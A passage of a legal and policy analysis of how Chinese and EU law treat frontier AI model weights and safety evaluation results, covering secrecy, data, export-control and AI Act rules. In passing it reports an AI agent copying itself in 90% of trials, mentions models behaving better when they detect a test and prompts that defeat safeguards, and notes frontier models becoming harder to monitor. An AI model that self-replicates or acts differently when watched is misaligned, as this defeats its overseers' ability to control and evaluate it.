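| Rules on software vulnerabilities | In force since 2021 | Software flaws, including those an AI model finds |
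| Registration before export | In force since October 16, 2026 | 23 AI technologies |
| Revised export catalogue | Draft; comments closed on November 15, 2026 | The same 23 technologies |
| Tiered rules for open weights | Proposals by scholars | Open models, depending on how dangerous they are |
| National-security offence for leaking AI technology | Anonymous reporting | Leaks and theft |

### State secrets and work secrets

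Under the State Secrets Law, information becomes a state secret only when an authority classifies it through the legal procedure. Access is then restricted to certain people for a limited time. Secrets can come from science and technology, as well as from fields such as defence, diplomacy and economic development. The national secrecy administration can add other matters.

The secrecy administration and the ministries draw up lists of what is secret in each field. They only have to disclose these lists to the people concerned, so a company may not be able to check whether its work is on one. The head of an agency, or someone the head appoints, then applies the list to particular documents. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels of secrecy, while city-level bodies can use only the lower two. Secrecy normally lasts up to 30 years at the highest level and up to 10 at the lowest.

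Rules from 2015 on scientific and technological secrets extend this system to private laboratories. Officials must classify technology, regardless of who paid for the research, if its disclosure could weaken China's defences or make Chinese science less competitive internationally. If a company without the power to classify produces something that should be secret, it must protect the material and ask an authority to decide. An American developer that had paid for its own model would have no such duty.

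International competitiveness is a very broad test, and the weights of an unreleased frontier model could easily meet it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Officials could probably classify those models. They couldn't classify DeepSeek's published weights, because the 2015 rules don't allow them to classify technology that is already public in China or abroad, or whose spread they can't effectively control.

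Cheung and Wang argue that open weights suit Beijing partly because government and military users can run the models offline and fine-tune them on classified data. As in the United States, officials could then classify the fine-tuned copy but not the original.

Whether a test result is secret depends on what the test covered and who ran it. The results are almost certainly secret if the army measures how well a model attacks a replica of a Chinese power grid, and almost certainly not if a company runs a public programming test. Many results fall between these extremes. A company that guesses wrong can face criminal charges, because even after someone has shared material, secrecy officials can tell a court that it was secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database of Chinese oil wells that he had regarded as ordinary commercial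 information.

The Counter-Espionage Law adds to the uncertainty. It covers state secrets and, since 2023, documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define. A Chinese researcher might therefore hesitate to email unpublished results on cyberattacks to a foreign colleague, even if nobody has classified them.

The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that an agency produces or obtains in its work and that isn't a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked. The law leaves the details to separate rules. A regulator's copy of a company's test results could be a work secret, but the company's own copy isn't one just because the results are sensitive.

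Chinese regulators receive copies of many AI evaluation results. Before launching a public AI service that could shape opinion, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the newsletter chinapolicy. Companies had filed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025. The assessments mostly test what a chatbot tells the public, including about politics, and focus much less on whether it could help someone build a weapon. The regulator could treat its copy of an assessment as a work secret, but the company could usually still publish its own version.

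### Important data and core data

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so it can cover both a file of weights and a test report. It defines core data as data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The law doesn't define important data, but regulations that took effect in January 2025 define it as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused.

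The weights of a model that is good at breaking into computer networks could fit the description of important data. In practice, whether they do depends on lists that ministries and local governments draw up. Under rules from March 2024, a company doesn't need the security assessment for sending important data abroad unless an authority has notified it, or announced publicly, that its data is important. If no authority has done so, a developer can usually treat its weights as ordinary data for this purpose.

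After a notice from the authorities, the developer would have to assess its risks regularly and report to regulators. It would also have to pass the internet regulator's security assessment before sending the file abroad. It is hard to see how a company could pass this assessment and then offer the file to anyone in the world.

A voluntary national standard from 2024, GB/T 43697, gives officials some grounds for sending such a notice. It offers guidance on identifying important data, and one of its criteria is whether the data affects China's scientific strength or concerns items under export control. Its examples include source code, important parameters, experimental data and test reports. The drafters were probably thinking of industrial processes, but an official could easily apply these words to model weights and capability evaluations, and more easily still if the most advanced models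 were added to the export catalogue.

### The two systems of export control

China regulates technology exports under two sets of rules. The Export Control Law covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, other items that matter to national security, and related technical documents and data. It also applies when a Chinese company or citizen supplies a controlled item to a foreign organisation or person, which makes it similar to the American deemed-export rule.

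The technology controlled by the Commerce Ministry's order on rare-earth technology (2025) included design drawings, process parameters and simulation data. Exporters also needed a licence for *unlisted* goods, technology or services if they knew that these would substantially help rare-earth mining or processing abroad. China suspended the order a month later during trade talks with the United States. But the ministry could write a similar order for AI, listing model weights and test data, and use the same catch-all rule to stop a Chinese engineer from helping a foreign laboratory.

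The other system is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) describes the catalogue as having a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted ones. To export a restricted technology, a company must get preliminary approval before it negotiates seriously with a foreign buyer, and then a licence after signing the contract. When the Commerce Ministry revised the catalogue in July 2025, it confirmed that dual-use technologies come under export control rules instead of the catalogue.

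The catalogue already had some AI entries before October 2026. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists AI interactive interfaces and personalised recommendation. Officials added both in August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's recommendation algorithm in a sale. Neither entry naturally describes a large language model's weights.

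### The rules on software vulnerabilities

China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities are the closest existing model for how the state might handle AI safety findings. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Independent researchers may report flaws to the ministry but don't have to. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has released a fix, and they may not publish tools made to exploit it. They also may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the maker.

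The government takes prompt reporting seriously. In November 2021 Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of websites used to record their activity. The company told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as the rules allow, but didn't promptly tell the ministry, so the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

These rules worry foreign governments because Chinese officials can learn about a flaw before the rest of the world has a fix. The industry ministry passes reports to other agencies. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that some of these reports go to bodies that work with the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign espionage.

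The rules already affect AI evaluations that use real software. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's model finds twenty unknown flaws in a popular web browser during a test. The laboratory can report them to the browser's maker, but it can't send the details to a British testing institute that wants to verify the result. It could probably still tell the institute how many flaws the model found.

It is less clear whether the rules cover flaws in the model itself. A bug that lets an intruder take over a chatbot's server is plainly a software vulnerability. A prompt that defeats the chatbot's safeguards might be one too, although the developer may have no reliable fix to release. A finding that a model behaves better when it detects a test doesn't count as a vulnerability, because it isn't a security flaw in a product.

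Beijing could write similar rules for AI. A duty to report serious safety findings quickly would be sensible, because officials can't respond to a danger they don't know about. But it would be a mistake to ban telling foreigners about such findings in open-weight models. Companies worldwide run Chinese models on their own computers, and they can't protect themselves from a problem that only its discoverers and the Chinese government know about.

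### The debate over open models in 2026

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) summarises the options as simple licensing for weaker models and much closer control of stronger ones, whether closed or open. Officials also considered barring some models from public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

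Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was consulting companies about controls on training data and chip designs too, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). These reports all described private meetings. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* pointed out at the time that the government had not made a decision or published a rule.

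#### A new offence?

Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang. FDD says the same Reuters report discusses tougher criminal penalties for people who distil Chinese models. These may be two parts of one proposal.

The National Security Law imposes broad duties but contains almost no punishments, so the government would probably need to change the Criminal Law as well. Since 2021 the Criminal Law has punished people who steal trade secrets for foreign organisations or illegally pass secrets to them, so someone who stole a closed model's weights for a foreign company could already go to prison. A new offence would matter more if it covered disclosures that the developer didn't object to, or if it let prosecutors treat an engineer's careless conversation as a threat to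 the state. A vague offence could also deter employees from warning outsiders that a model was dangerous. The ministries' October announcement didn't include a new offence.

#### Companies that leave China

The Chinese government had already tightened control over technology companies that wanted to move abroad. FDD reports that new regulations in June 2026 restricted outbound investment and expanded export controls.

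The best-known case is Manus, an AI agent startup that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the laws on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. According to FDD, Chinese authorities were still investigating Manus in July 2026 for possible export-control violations.

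The Manus case is mainly about whether founders can take software, staff and know-how out of China by moving or selling their company. The weights of a frontier model are less central because Manus relied heavily on other companies' models. A foreign competitor that buys a company can get its technology without being sent a file.

#### Tiered governance and Xi's speech

Chinese scholars have proposed sorting open models by how dangerous they are. In May 2026, the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels, as Cheung and Wang describe:

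- Companies would file basic and general-purpose open technology with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls.
- Companies would generally not open-source core technology that bears on national security, except in a limited and tightly controlled way.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants to ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. The weapons criterion is easier to defend. Many capable programming models can find some software flaws, so without a high threshold the vulnerability criterion could forbid almost any useful open model.

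Neither proposal has legal force. The roundtable took place at a court, but Chen was giving a scholar's opinion, not describing a judgment.

On July 17, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues convincingly against some observers' conclusion that Beijing had rejected restrictions. Of Xi's four main points, the one after openness was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. He also called for better measures to guard against loss of control. Chinese leaders have long promised both development and security, without saying in advance which takes priority when they conflict.

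Webster expects Chinese officials to curb open releases only when they see security risks that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits and can't be reduced in other ways. A cyberattack or pathogen created with a Chinese model could change their minds. A threat to Communist Party rule is less likely to change them, because the state already watches its internet closely and building a large private AI service takes expensive hardware. Officials may also think they have time, since dangers should usually appear first in the stronger American models.

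### What the October 2026 draft would control

On October 16, three months after Xi's speech, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue (Commerce Ministry Announcement No. 48, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

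*What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) gives some of the draft's thresholds for AI, including more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capabilities among the world's top ten. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, so it is a good guide to the official explanation but not an independent source. The article doesn't explain whether a model must meet all of these thresholds or only some. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the size threshold.

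The ministries would ban exports of models of any size trained on China's core data and restrict exports of those trained on important data. This rule is easier to justify than a parameter limit, because a model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data. But a foreign customer can't easily check what data a model was trained on, and even the developer may not know whether an authority would consider some of that data important.

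The ministries would also restrict high-performing AI agents and ban exports of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the list also includes designs for some advanced AI chips.

Two entries deal with cyber capabilities. In *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue*, Xie and Huang (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministries would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. The reach of these entries depends largely on how officials apply them to general-purpose models. A tool built only to write computer viruses is easy to identify, but a good programming model can do some of the same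 work.

#### Which kinds of access count as exports?

China's proposal treats remote access very differently from the US Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. A ministry spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Propose to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) prints the spokesperson's answers, which give these results for a restricted model:

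| How foreigners would get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or another online service | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on a local device | Not a technology export |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| On a customer's own servers abroad | An export that normally needs a licence |
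| As a new open-source release | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| As technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

This is much clearer than the American position. A bank in Jakarta could keep using a Chinese model over the internet without worrying that each prompt was an export, and a hacker who needs only the model's answers would be just as free to use it. It also shows that the ministries mainly want to keep control of the technology rather than stop foreigners from using it.

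The treatment of open source is friendly but less permissive than the American exclusion for published material. A Chinese company would need a licence to publish a restricted model, although the government promises to grant it almost as soon as the company applies. Officials would therefore learn of the release beforehand, and they could later slow or refuse approvals without building a new system. The promise also seems to cover only restricted technologies. A company couldn't expect a licence to publish a model trained on core data, because the ministries would ban its export.

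The draft is more lenient on frontier models than Chen Bing's proposal. Both divide technology into ordinary, sensitive and banned levels. But Chen would require a security assessment before a company published a frontier model, while under the draft the company would get an automatic licence. On open weights, the ministries seem to have sided with Xi's encouragement of openness while keeping the power to impose restrictions later.

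#### What is already in force

The catalogue was still a draft when public comments closed on November 15, but the ministries made registration compulsory from the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner's control. The last requirement would cover a deal like the sale of Manus if the company had listed technology in China.

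To register, which is not the same as getting a licence, the company tells the ministry who will receive the technology, where it will go, what it is for and roughly what it is worth. The company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. The requirement also covers transfers that had begun but not finished by October 16.

Open releases continued after the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's new model became available to download in the same period. This suggests that registration hadn't become a hidden ban, at least in its first week.

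The draft mostly doesn't restrict evaluation results, because a table of scores isn't a technology that someone could use to build a model. Evaluation methods are a harder case. Software that makes an ordinary model much better at finding security flaws could itself be restricted, and the laboratory that developed it could need a licence to send it to a foreign tester. The laboratory could avoid the problem by publishing the method, with an automatic licence if necessary, but some methods are too dangerous to publish.

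### What Chinese laboratories publish about risks

Chinese researchers have published alarming results with no apparent consequences under the secrecy laws. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an AI agent running on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B made a working copy of itself in 90% of trials. The researchers described this as crossing a red line.

The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a broader set of tests in July 2025, covering seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable danger. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Later that year Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety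 organisation, began publishing regular comparisons of Chinese and foreign models.

Companies have published less. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation with its September 2025 *Nature* article on the R1 model. It acknowledged that the model was much less safe without the extra filters DeepSeek uses in its own service, which is a useful warning for anyone who downloads the weights. Outsiders have relied heavily on tests by the American and British governments to assess the hacking abilities of newer models such as Kimi K3.

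State secrecy doesn't seem to be the main reason for this gap. Publishing detailed risk tests takes time and invites bad publicity, and Chinese regulators have concentrated on what chatbots tell the public. The export catalogue could give companies that want to sell abroad a new reason not to publish their best scores, if a model's place in the world's top ten helps decide whether it needs a licence.

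## How does EU law treat weights and evaluation results?

EU law mostly treats a frontier model as a commercial product that its developer must test and guard. The EU's export control list doesn't name model weights, so a European company can usually send its weights abroad without a licence. The EU can classify its own test results, but a company's report to the EU's AI regulator is normally a confidential business document. National governments could set much stricter rules, though none seems to have put AI models on an export list.

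### Who decides?

The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. France and Germany, for example, run their own intelligence agencies and classify their own documents. A government can also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. But the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to let governments set aside EU law just by citing security, so a government may have to explain why it needs the exception.

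Trade policy is an EU power, so one export control regulation and one main list of controlled items apply in all 27 member countries, but national authorities issue the licences and can control additional items. The AI Act covers AI models that companies place on the EU market, including American and Chinese models.

### Export control

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, sets the European Union's common export rules. A company needs a licence to export anything listed in the regulation's Annex I, which covers software and technology as well as goods. Emailing a file to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them online, is an export. A company can send almost any listed item from one EU country to another without a licence.

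The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. A developer in Paris could give a Brazilian engineer on its staff access to its weights without this counting as an export to Brazil, even if the weights were on the list. Narrower rules on technical assistance can apply to foreigners who are only visiting, if the assistance relates to weapons.

#### Does the list cover weights?

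The current version of Annex I took effect on November 20, 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), by the export software company AEB, summarises the Commission's additions, which include chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits and some information-security libraries, but not AI models. The EU therefore controls some of the hardware needed to train a frontier model, but doesn't specifically control the model.

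An older entry in Annex I could cover a few specialised models. It lists software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or change how it runs. If a company fine-tuned a model solely to write such programs, officials could argue that the entry applies. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking, because nobody specially designed it for that. Weights also may not count as software, because the regulation defines software as programs, or sequences of instructions, and weights are numbers that a program uses.

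Some evaluation results fit the Annex I list better than weights do. The list controls technology required to produce certain pathogens and toxins. If a model gives correct, detailed instructions for growing a listed virus, a laboratory in Madrid may need a licence to send the transcript to a tester in London, though it wouldn't need one to send only the headline score. The entry on intrusion technology exempts people who report a vulnerability so that somebody can fix it, which should protect most ordinary security research.

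The Commission can't add weights to Annex I on its own initiative. It updates the list to reflect commitments that member states have made in international export-control groups. The most relevant is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus and includes Russia, so Russia can block new controls there. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) describes controls that EU member states endorsed even though the groups couldn't agree on them unanimously. Member states could probably add model weights in the same way if enough of them wanted to.

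#### Published weights and research

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) exempts "information 'in the public domain'" and basic scientific research from export controls on technology. Software has a similar exemption. Information is in the public domain if people can pass it on with no restrictions other than copyright. Most open-weight models would qualify even if the EU added weights to its control list, although a licence that forbids users to share the file could create doubt.

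The law is less clear on whether someone can publish controlled information for the first time without a licence. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, that he needed an export licence to send an American journal a paper on making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the question remains open.

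If the EU added weights to its control list, the Dutch government's position would mean that a developer might need a licence for a new open release, even though people could freely share the file afterwards. The US exclusion for published material is more generous, because posting the weights takes them outside the controls. If the EU does add weights, it should say clearly whether developers may publish them.

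#### The catch-all

A company may also need a licence for an unlisted item that could contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to missiles that carry them. The same applies to some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. A national authority can tell the company that it needs a licence. If the company knows about the intended use, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require one.

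Some governments have gone further. A European Commission notice (2026) shows that exporters in Flanders and Wallonia need a licence if they merely have grounds to suspect a use covered by the catch-all. A Belgian developer that received a suspicious request for its weights from a missile institute could therefore need a licence before it had firm proof.

The catch-all could stop a transfer to a known weapons programme, but it doesn't work well as a general control on frontier models. Its military branch mainly covers items that will go into military equipment or be used to develop, produce or maintain it. It may not cover a model that an army runs to find flaws in foreign networks. It is also unclear whether China counts as embargoed, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration whose legal effect governments dispute.

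A separate catch-all covers surveillance technology that buyers may use for repression or serious human rights violations. It could apply to a system built to monitor dissidents, but rarely to the weights of a general-purpose model.

#### National lists

A member state can control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. This is the quickest way for a European government to restrict model weights, because it doesn't need agreement from the other 26 member states.

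Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, describes three countries' lists as of July 2026. Spain's list includes quantum computers and surveillance systems, the Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment, and Finland's covers high-performance chips and related computers and technology. None of the three covers AI models. Lester notes that the general notes in Annex I also apply to the national lists, so a government that added weights to its list would presumably have to respect the public-domain exemption.

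The lists normally cover exports to anywhere outside the EU. Once the Commission has published a country's list, other member states can require licences for the same items, but they don't have to. A company could therefore avoid one country's control fairly easily by moving its weights to a subsidiary in another member state and exporting them from there, unless the authorities there intervened.

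Neither the Commission's 2025 and 2026 updates nor the published national lists show a move to control AI models. In January 2025, the Commission recommended that member states review European investments abroad in AI, chips and quantum technology, but the recommendation wasn't binding and didn't restrict exports of files. The head of Mistral AI, Europe's largest AI company, has warned that Europe could itself lose access to the best American and Chinese models, according to dpa-AFX's *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026).

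The legal position could change after the European Commission finishes evaluating the Dual-Use Regulation. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from July 23 to October 15, 2026. Governments could use the evaluation to clarify how the rules apply to weights and remote access, but changing the regulation itself would require new legislation.

### When is a test result EU classified information?

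The Commission's security rules define EU classified information as material that carries an EU security marking and whose unauthorised disclosure could harm the EU or its member states. The four levels range from Restricted, for information whose disclosure would be disadvantageous, to Top Secret, for information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave harm. People may read classified information only if they need it for their work, and every level except Restricted also requires a security clearance.

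Unlike the American rules, these rules don't require the government to own or control the information. In practice, though, classified material enters the system through an EU body, a member state, a foreign government or an international organisation. The rules bind the Commission's staff and people who agree to handle the material, such as contractors. They don't give the Commission a general power to stop a private company from disclosing information.

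If the Commission tests a model and finds that the model can shut down a power grid, the Commission can classify the result. It could also classify a report that combines several companies' results with a member state's secret assessment of a hostile hacking group. When a government sends the Commission a classified test, the Commission must keep the marking and can't declassify the test or pass it on without that government's consent.

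A company's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, normally isn't classified, because the company writes it to comply with a product law and no official has marked it secret. The Commission can protect it as "sensitive non-classified" information, which needs careful handling but not the full procedures for state secrets. Officials might later classify their own copy of a particularly dangerous annex, but the developer's original would remain unclassified.

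Anyone in the EU can request a Commission document, but the Commission can refuse even if the document is unclassified. It can do so to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can also refuse on grounds of public security, however strong the public interest in disclosure. A journalist who requested a developer's full report on biological risks would probably get very little of it.

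National law can reach further than the EU's rules. German criminal law, for example, defines state secrets as facts, objects or knowledge that only a limited group can access and that must be kept from foreign powers to prevent serious harm to Germany's external security. They don't have to be officially classified or owned by the government, so the American ownership condition isn't universal among democracies. In an extreme case, a prosecutor could argue that the weights of an exceptionally dangerous German model are a state secret, and that an employee who passed them to a foreign intelligence service committed treason.

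### What the AI Act requires instead

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the models' risks, secure the models and answer the Commission's questions. It doesn't make weights or test results state secrets. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026.

The Act leaves national security powers with the member states. It also excludes AI systems sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. A targeting system built for one army is therefore outside the Act, but the Act still covers a public chatbot that the developer also sells to an army. The exclusion refers to AI systems and doesn't mention models, so it is debatable whether it covers a model trained only for a defence ministry.

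The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Developers that plan a release still have to prepare their evidence beforehand, which narrows the exemption. But the Act may not cover a dangerous model that a company keeps only for internal research, even though thieves would want its weights just as much.

#### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition, or after learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

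The Commission must publish a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets. This is more open than the American system, where the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified.

Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This security duty protects weights from theft but does not restrict the developer's own decisions to share them. A company could break the law by leaving its weights on a poorly protected server, but could comply while deliberately sending them to a partner in Brazil, a transfer that export controls would target.

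#### The Commission's power to test

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's evaluation results and other documents. The AI Office can test the model itself if these aren't enough to check compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Independent experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf.

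The developer may have to provide access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act doesn't mention weights here, and most tests wouldn't need a copy of them. Testing on the developer's servers seems safer, since storing several companies' weights together in Brussels would create an especially valuable target for spies.

If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A company that ignores the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish its evaluations.

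*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, an open letter from several AI policy groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves. This is a sensible priority, since a legal right to test a model is of little use if the regulator doesn't have enough people who can do it well.

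#### Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep the information they receive confidential. The article protects trade secrets and source code, public and national security interests, and information classified under EU or national law. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it.

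The article mainly limits what regulators and their experts can do with a company's information. It doesn't stop the company from publishing its own results. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, so the Commission could tell hospitals about a serious new danger without releasing the test that revealed it. Confidential material can go to a regulator outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection.

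#### Open models

The EU AI Act exempts developers of many open-weight models from providing technical documentation. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, because publishing their weights doesn't make them safer.

No provision bans a developer from publishing a systemic-risk model, but the developer would have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks before publication. Once the model was published, the Commission's power to order a recall would be almost useless.

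### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its legal duties. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

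That chapter asks developers to do three things that matter here.

- **Report:** A developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model. The model report explains the evaluations, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.
- **Protect:** A developer guards unreleased weights against outside attackers and insiders, with measures such as encryption and strict limits on access.
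- **Publish:** A developer publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Developers should give the AI Office the model report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report. This is a weakness in the European approach, because the Commission might not read the full test results until the public already has the model, even though the two-week notification rule lets it learn early that a powerful model exists. The American framework, despite its secrecy, is meant to give officials access before release.

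The report goes to the AI Office without redactions, except those that national security law requires. An American developer could therefore leave out a result from the NSA's classified benchmark without breaking the Code. The developer should still include its own test of the same ability.

The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services among the attackers that every developer must plan for, but it does mention other threats that a developer should expect, and for a frontier model those surely include spies. The duty to protect weights ends when the developer publishes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption is reasonable and resembles the one in the American rule of January 2025.

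Developers also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. A dangerous capability found in laboratory testing isn't by itself a serious incident, so it would normally go into the model report.

### When the duties take effect

| Date | What applies |
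|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models; Article 78 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to demand information, test models and impose fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 |

The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but the provisions on general-purpose AI stayed on schedule (Pearce, 2026). The Commission can therefore already fine a company that fails to secure a new systemic-risk model.

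### One dangerous finding, step by step

Suppose a developer in Paris has trained a systemic-risk model and signed the Code. Shortly before release, its testers find that the model can break into a simulated hospital network without human help. The developer adds safeguards and describes the finding in the model report it sends to the AI Office.

| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| AI Office staff working on the case | The full report, apart from any redactions that national security law requires |
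| Independent experts helping the AI Office | What they need for their task, in confidence |
| The AI Board | Information about the AI Office's plans and measures, but no general right to the report |
| A national AI regulator | Relevant information, if it needs this to investigate a high-risk system built on the model |
| National intelligence services | Nothing automatically, although officials could pass on a warning |
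| Competitors and the public | The published summary |

The national regulator can ask the AI Office for help only if it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself and still can't finish its investigation. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. A regulator that was merely curious about the hospital test would not be entitled to the report.

Suppose a French security agency has secretly tested the same model and found it can also break into military networks. France can classify that result and withhold it from the Commission under the treaty exception for essential security interests. The AI Office might then approve of safeguards that French experts know to be inadequate. France could instead share a short warning, or give the full result only to cleared officials.

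France would have a much weaker case for stopping the developer from reporting its own finding about hospitals. EU law requires the developer to report it, and the treaty exception lets only governments withhold information. France could reasonably insist that the developer remove anything it learned under a classified defence contract, such as the layout of a military network. If France tried to classify the whole report, the EU's courts might have to decide whether France was protecting its security or only a French company.

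The Commission may be the first public authority to learn that the model can attack hospitals, but France is mostly responsible for defending its own networks, so the Commission's AI Office would need to warn the right national officials quickly. Article 78 of the AI Act permits this, but the Act doesn't set up a dedicated channel for passing such findings to national security agencies.

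## What do restrictions on weights achieve, and what do they do to open release?

Restricting a frontier model's weights can keep its abilities from most outsiders for a few months. Defenders can do a lot with that time in cybersecurity, but probably not in biology. The restrictions that the United States has tried don't apply to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. China makes most of the best open-weight models. If a country limited only its own developers' open releases, it would lose much of the benefit of open models and remove little of the danger.

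The case for restriction depends on four claims, and it fails if any of them is false:

- The weights give their holder a dangerous ability.
- Rivals don't already have an equally good model.
- The developer can keep the weights secret.
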